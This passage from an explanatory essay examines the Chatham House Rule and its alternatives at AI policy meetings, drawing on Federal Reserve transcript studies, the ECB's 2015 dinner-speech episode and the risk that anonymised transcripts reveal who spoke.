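These are personal accounts from people interested in a post about the rule's faults, so they can't show how often breaches happen, but they do show that the rule was in regular use. One commenter named the Beneficial AI workshop of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the annual workshops of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley as events that used it. Another had run LessWrong meetups in Berlin under the rule and found that guests easily remembered not to pass on personal remarks but didn't instinctively keep the guest list private.

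### Alternative rules

The AI Security Forum, an event for people who work on protecting AI systems, sets information-sharing terms session by session. Under its *Information Sharing Policy* (2024), organisers record some sessions for publication, after giving speakers the chance to opt out, and hold others under the rule. Elsewhere, participants may use what they hear but should be discreet with sensitive details. Organisers state which terms apply on a slide, in a spoken announcement and in the programme.

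The policy is less clear about the press. It describes the event as off the record and defines this as a ban on quoting any attendee, which is looser than Chatham House's definition. The ban also seems to conflict with the recordings, which anybody can watch and presumably quote.

The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, used a "slightly amended" rule for a meeting on how news organisations should tell readers about their use of AI. CNTI's *AI Disclosure Models for News* lists every guest's name and employer, for transparency. Reports could include unattributed quotations but could not identify a speaker, even indirectly, without their approval. The hosts also asked guests not to post anything during the event.

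Publishing the list makes some speakers easier to identify, since OpenAI and Microsoft each had only one employee among the 28 guests.

The Ditchley Foundation, which runs private conferences on international affairs, bans attribution but doesn't require participants to conceal who attended. Under the rule it printed for a September 2025 conference, participants may use the substance of what they heard but may never disclose who said it, even if they heard it outside the formal sessions. Ditchley had applied the same rule to a conference on AI and national security earlier that year. A LessWrong commenter proposed much the same rule and called it the "Masked Ball Rule".

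Garrabrant also suggested letting people waive their protection at the end of an event if they had said nothing they minded seeing in public. A commenter disliked ending with paperwork, since people tend to remember how an event ended. A more serious drawback is that each waiver leaves fewer people who could have made the remaining unattributed remarks, so someone who spoke in confidence may become easier to identify.

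| Alternative | Objection it meets | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for each session (AI Security Forum) | Hosts use the rule from habit, and participants don't know what it covers. | Outsiders still cannot check remarks from the closed sessions. |
| Unattributed remarks with a public guest list (CNTI) | Attendance is hard to hide, and outsiders cannot see which interests were in the room. | The list helps people guess who spoke, and may keep some guests away. |
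| Ban on attribution only (Ditchley) | Attendance is hard to hide. | Nobody has to publish a list, so outsiders may learn no more than before. |
| Opt-in secrecy about attendance (Garrabrant) | Attendance is hard to hide, but a few people need it hidden. | Asking for secrecy draws attention. |
| Waivers at the end (Garrabrant) | Outsiders have nobody to question or hold to a claim. | The speakers whom outsiders most want to question may be the least willing to agree. |
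| Recording, with approval of quotations (Dutton) | Outsiders have nobody to question, and reports of meetings are inaccurate. | A recording can leak, and cautious speakers may keep quiet. |

Hosts can combine these options. For a workshop intended to advise governments, they could publish the guest list, leave the debate unattributed and invite participants to sign the recommendations. Publishing the list would be a mistake for a track-two meeting where being seen with the other side could end someone's career. The original rule is better for such a meeting, despite the difficulty of keeping it.

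## Evidence on candour, accountability and whether the rule is kept

No published study appears to have tested the Chatham House Rule directly, by comparing similar groups' discussions of the same subject with and without it. The best evidence on candour comes from a committee whose members learned, with almost no warning, that the public would one day be able to read everything they had said.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

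The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in Washington and the 12 presidents of its regional banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes survived. Staff recorded over the tapes, but only after typing up nearly every word and filing a copy. Most members learned this in October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts once they were five years old, and later extended the policy to new ones.

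Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that members would stop testing half-formed ideas if they expected publication, leaving "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Defenders of the Chatham House Rule make much the same argument. Because members had neither chosen nor expected the change, researchers could check whether Greenspan was right.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examined whether the prospect of publication made members of the Federal Open Market Committee less willing to disagree. It focused on what members said in meetings, because formal votes hide most disagreement. Meade (2005) had already read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded how each member responded to Greenspan's proposals. Voting members objected to the proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%. Meade and Stasavage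 compared 72 meetings from those years and found that members voiced less dissent once they knew about the transcripts.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect, based on 5,570 recommendations that members made between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chairman by at least a quarter of a percentage point 29% of the time. Afterwards, the rate of such disagreement fell by about ten percentage points among governors and four among regional presidents. These figures adjust only imperfectly for forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment, and members might have agreed more in the 1990s because the economy was calmer.

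### Why one study found gains as well as losses

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Hansen, McMahon and Prat dealt with this problem by comparing members with each other. A newcomer has more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of her, so publication should affect her more than it affects a colleague whose reputation is settled. A recession, by contrast, affects what everyone talks about. They followed the 19 people who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after.

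The study used software to count words, questions and numbers and to sort the text into 40 topics. It also separated the two main parts of each meeting. Members prepare for the discussion of the economy, but in the discussion of policy they have to react to the chairman's proposal.

| Measure | Change for all members | Change for newer members relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
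| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Words spoken, policy discussion | +30% | No clear difference |

The percentages are relative to the average before November 1993, and "veterans" had about 20 more years at the Fed. The last column is more reliable, partly because the Fed began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections and made the overall fall in statements look larger.

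The policy discussion supports much of Greenspan's fear. Newer members asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower set of topics and became more likely than veterans to go along with his proposals. That last effect was small, at 3.5%, and was not statistically significant when the researchers sorted the text into 70 topics instead of 40. They also found no significant difference between newer and older members using Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent, although the result pointed in the same direction.

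But newer members also seem to have prepared more. Relative to veterans, they cited more figures and raised a wider range of topics in the economic discussion than before. To gauge whether the better preparation outweighed the greater caution, Hansen and colleagues scored members as influential if others went on to discuss the topics they had raised. Newer members gained influence, including over what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting.

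Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity, but they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. Their measure also has a weakness, because a member can get everybody talking about a worry that turns out to be mistaken. Members may also have cited some of the extra figures to impress future readers.

Iaryczower and colleagues also found a net gain from openness, but for a different reason. They doubt that preparation matters much on a committee with so many staff to help it. In their model, members who habitually favour high or low rates suppress that bias when outsiders can see their recommendations, because they want to look competent and impartial. They estimate that openness made correct recommendations more likely overall, though it helped in recessions and did harm in booms. Whether a recommendation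 was correct can't be observed directly, so this result depends on the model's estimate of whether the economy needed higher or lower rates.

Publication may also lead people to have their frankest conversations outside the meeting. Calomiris (2020) reports that governors cast only 4 of the committee's 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, and describes members settling embarrassing disagreements before or after meetings. One former governor recalled that Greenspan visited each governor privately in the week before a meeting to explain the position he was inclined to take. These visits probably don't account for the results above, since Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they excluded the governors.

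### A laboratory committee

Laboratory evidence is less favourable to openness. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) gave members of small committees private information of varying accuracy and had them discuss it and vote under three levels of transparency. Transparency made the committees worse at pooling what their members knew, both in discussion and in the vote.

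An experiment avoids the main difficulty with the Fed studies, which is that a recession began partway through the period they cover. But the participants in this one received their information from the experimenters, so they couldn't respond to scrutiny by gathering more, which was the main benefit that Hansen and colleagues found. The two results are therefore compatible, since openness can make people share less of what they know while giving them a reason to learn more.

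### How far this applies to AI meetings

The Fed studies compare publication by name with what members believed was secrecy. The rule falls between the two because it allows publication without names, so it can help only people who fear attribution. Greenspan also worried that markets would react if they learned which future moves the committee was considering, and leaving out the names would not have prevented that. An official with an unannounced policy or an engineer with a trade secret has the same reason to keep quiet at an AI workshop, even under the rule.

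The people a speaker most wants to impress may be in the room at an AI meeting, including a rival company, a possible employer, a funder and the official who will write the regulations. The rule does not hide the speaker's remarks from any of them. It probably helps a researcher more if their main worry is the press, or an employer who has sent nobody else to the meeting.

The results on dissent are harder to apply to AI meetings. The Fed's committee had one decision to make and a dominant chairman, and its members were used to agreeing with him in the end. An AI workshop usually has no proposal to agree on, and each participant is under pressure to repeat a different organisation's position. Naming speakers might therefore make the group disagree more. In some economic models of reputation, experts who are sure of their own ability exaggerate when outsiders are watching, in order to look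 clever. Campaigners and company lobbyists have an even more obvious reason to avoid conceding anything if their supporters or bosses will read their remarks.

The finding about newcomers seems the most useful for hosts of AI meetings. If junior people have the most to lose from a remark attributed to them, the rule should help them more than it helps a famous professor who has already said the same thing in public. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has checked it at an AI meeting.

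Hansen and colleagues point to the Bank of England as an example of how to get both benefits. Its rate-setting committee spends one day in free debate and the next reading out prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after eight years. The host of an AI meeting could likewise ask companies for prepared statements on the record and then apply the rule to the discussion. The companies would have to check their facts for the statements, and their staff could admit doubts in the discussion.

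### The European Central Bank's dinner speech

The best-documented case of outsiders losing money, or at least fearing they had, also comes from central banking. On 18 May 2015, Benoît Cœuré, the European Central Bank (ECB) executive board member responsible for market operations, spoke at a dinner in a London hotel. According to O'Donnell's *European watchdog challenges ECB for telling plans over dinner*, his audience included academics, bankers and hedge funds. One of the organisers was a research centre funded by the hedge fund Brevan Howard, according to The Irish Times' *O’Reilly challenges ECB for disclosing bond plans over dinner*.

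The ECB was then buying large quantities of government bonds to stimulate the economy. Cœuré said it would buy slightly more in May and June because fewer people trade during the summer holidays. Heavier buying tends to raise bond prices and weaken the euro, so this information was useful to anyone trading either.

MarketPulse reported that the ECB put the speech on its website at around 7 a.m. London time the next day and that the euro fell by about 1% against the dollar. ForexLive (2015) put the fall at more than 1.5%. Stock and bond prices jumped. An ECB spokesman said the speech had been under the Chatham House Rule and that the bank wouldn't normally publish such a speech. It had meant to publish this one when Cœuré delivered it, but an internal error delayed it until morning.

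The euro had also dropped sharply around the time he was speaking. The diners had an opportunity to trade on what they heard, but O'Donnell reported that it was unclear whether any of them had, or why the euro fell.

Emily O'Reilly (2015), the EU's ombudsman, wrote to the bank's president on 27 May asking for a detailed account. In its reply, the ECB (2015) denied that Cœuré had revealed anything new. It pointed to its published figures, which showed that weekly purchases had risen from €10 billion to €13.7 billion before he spoke. The second of two weekly reports at the higher level had appeared that same afternoon. The figures did disclose the amounts, but not why the bank was buying more or that it meant to continue through June, and the reaction on Tuesday morning suggests that many investors had not guessed.

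The bank nonetheless stopped sending speeches to journalists under embargo and added checks to make sure that texts appeared on time. In October, the ECB (2015) published principles for its board members' speeches and meetings, intended to keep market-sensitive information from reaching select groups first. It also agreed to publish the board members' meeting calendars about three months after the fact. By December, board members had agreed not to discuss monetary policy with journalists, investors or other outside interests in the seven days before a policy meeting. The European Ombudsman (2015) welcomed these changes, but wanted the bank to have a staff member at nearly every private meeting and to consider how to keep a record.

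A publishing error caused the delay, not the rule. But outsiders would have been worse off if the bank had relied on the rule alone. The diners could have used the information at once, while everyone else waited for one of them to pass it on. It would also have been less useful to outsiders, because the diners knew it came from the man in charge of the purchases, but a newspaper could have attributed it only to an unnamed participant.

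Most AI meetings can give their participants a similar advantage, even without moving a currency. Suppose an official mentions that a new testing requirement will probably exclude small models. Companies at the meeting can change their plans or start lobbying that week. An uninvited campaign group may not learn of the exemption until the draft appears, when it is harder to change. Nobody would see a price fall, so the advantage might never come to light. Prompt readouts would reduce it, and officials could avoid most of it by following the ECB's later practice of keeping sensitive news for public announcements.

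### Whether people keep the rule

Nobody seems to have counted breaches, and doing so would be difficult. If a participant tells a colleague over lunch who said what, there is no record of it, and the speaker may never find out. When a newspaper names the person who made a remark under the rule, the name could have come from a participant, a careless email or a good guess. Scott Garrabrant's confession that he had repeatedly revealed who attended is unusual mainly because he published it. The shortage of known breaches is weak evidence for either side, since few would be known whether people kept the rule or broke it discreetly.

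The Fed's history shows that confidentiality can also fail without any member leaking. Staff kept a record of who said what in its meetings, for a sensible administrative reason. Members didn't know about it, so they spoke for years on a false assumption about who would read their words. Political pressure led to the record's release up to 17 years after the first of the conversations.

The recordings behind the Athens Roundtable's anonymised reports carry the same risk for as long as they exist. A court or a parliament could demand them, and neither has agreed to the rule. AI companies face lawsuits and official inquiries, so the risk is real for their employees. A host can remove most of it by deleting the recording and the transcript that names speakers as soon as the report is finished, but then has no way to prove that the report is accurate.

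### What an anonymised transcript can give away

Speakers can sometimes be identified even after their names are deleted. In the Fed's economic discussion, each regional president by convention describes conditions in their own part of the country, so anyone who read about factories in Ohio or farms in Kansas could guess which bank's president was talking. Hansen and colleagues had the names and weren't trying to identify anyone, but they found that members differed greatly in which topics they dwelt on.

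AI specialists could be identified in an anonymised transcript by the subjects they keep raising. One participant might always return to biological weapons and another to the wording of the European Union's AI law, and both have probably written about their subject at length. An outsider could give a language model the transcript, a list of likely participants and samples of their published work, and ask it to match the speakers to the names. A person could do the same by hand, but would need days of reading and a strong motive, whereas a language model makes it easy enough to try out of curiosity.

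A speaker would be easier to identify from a long verbatim passage, which preserves habits of speech as well as opinions, than from a two-line summary, which preserves little beyond an opinion that several people in the room may share. A short participant list also helps, because picking one speaker out of 36 is much easier than finding an unknown author on the internet. A wrong identification can do harm too, because the person named can't easily clear herself without helping to expose someone else.

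Hosts who want to publish a detailed record without identifying speakers should paraphrase instead of quoting, combine similar points from different speakers and cut examples that only one person could have given. They should also avoid using labels such as "Participant 7" throughout, since these let a reader collect everything one person said and compare it with the writings of possible speakers. These steps make the record less useful to outsiders, who lose the exact words and can no longer tell whether two arguments came from the same person. For a meeting between competitors or rival governments, that loss is probably justified. At a public-policy workshop with few sensitive remarks, asking speakers to approve their own quotations would preserve more of the discussion.
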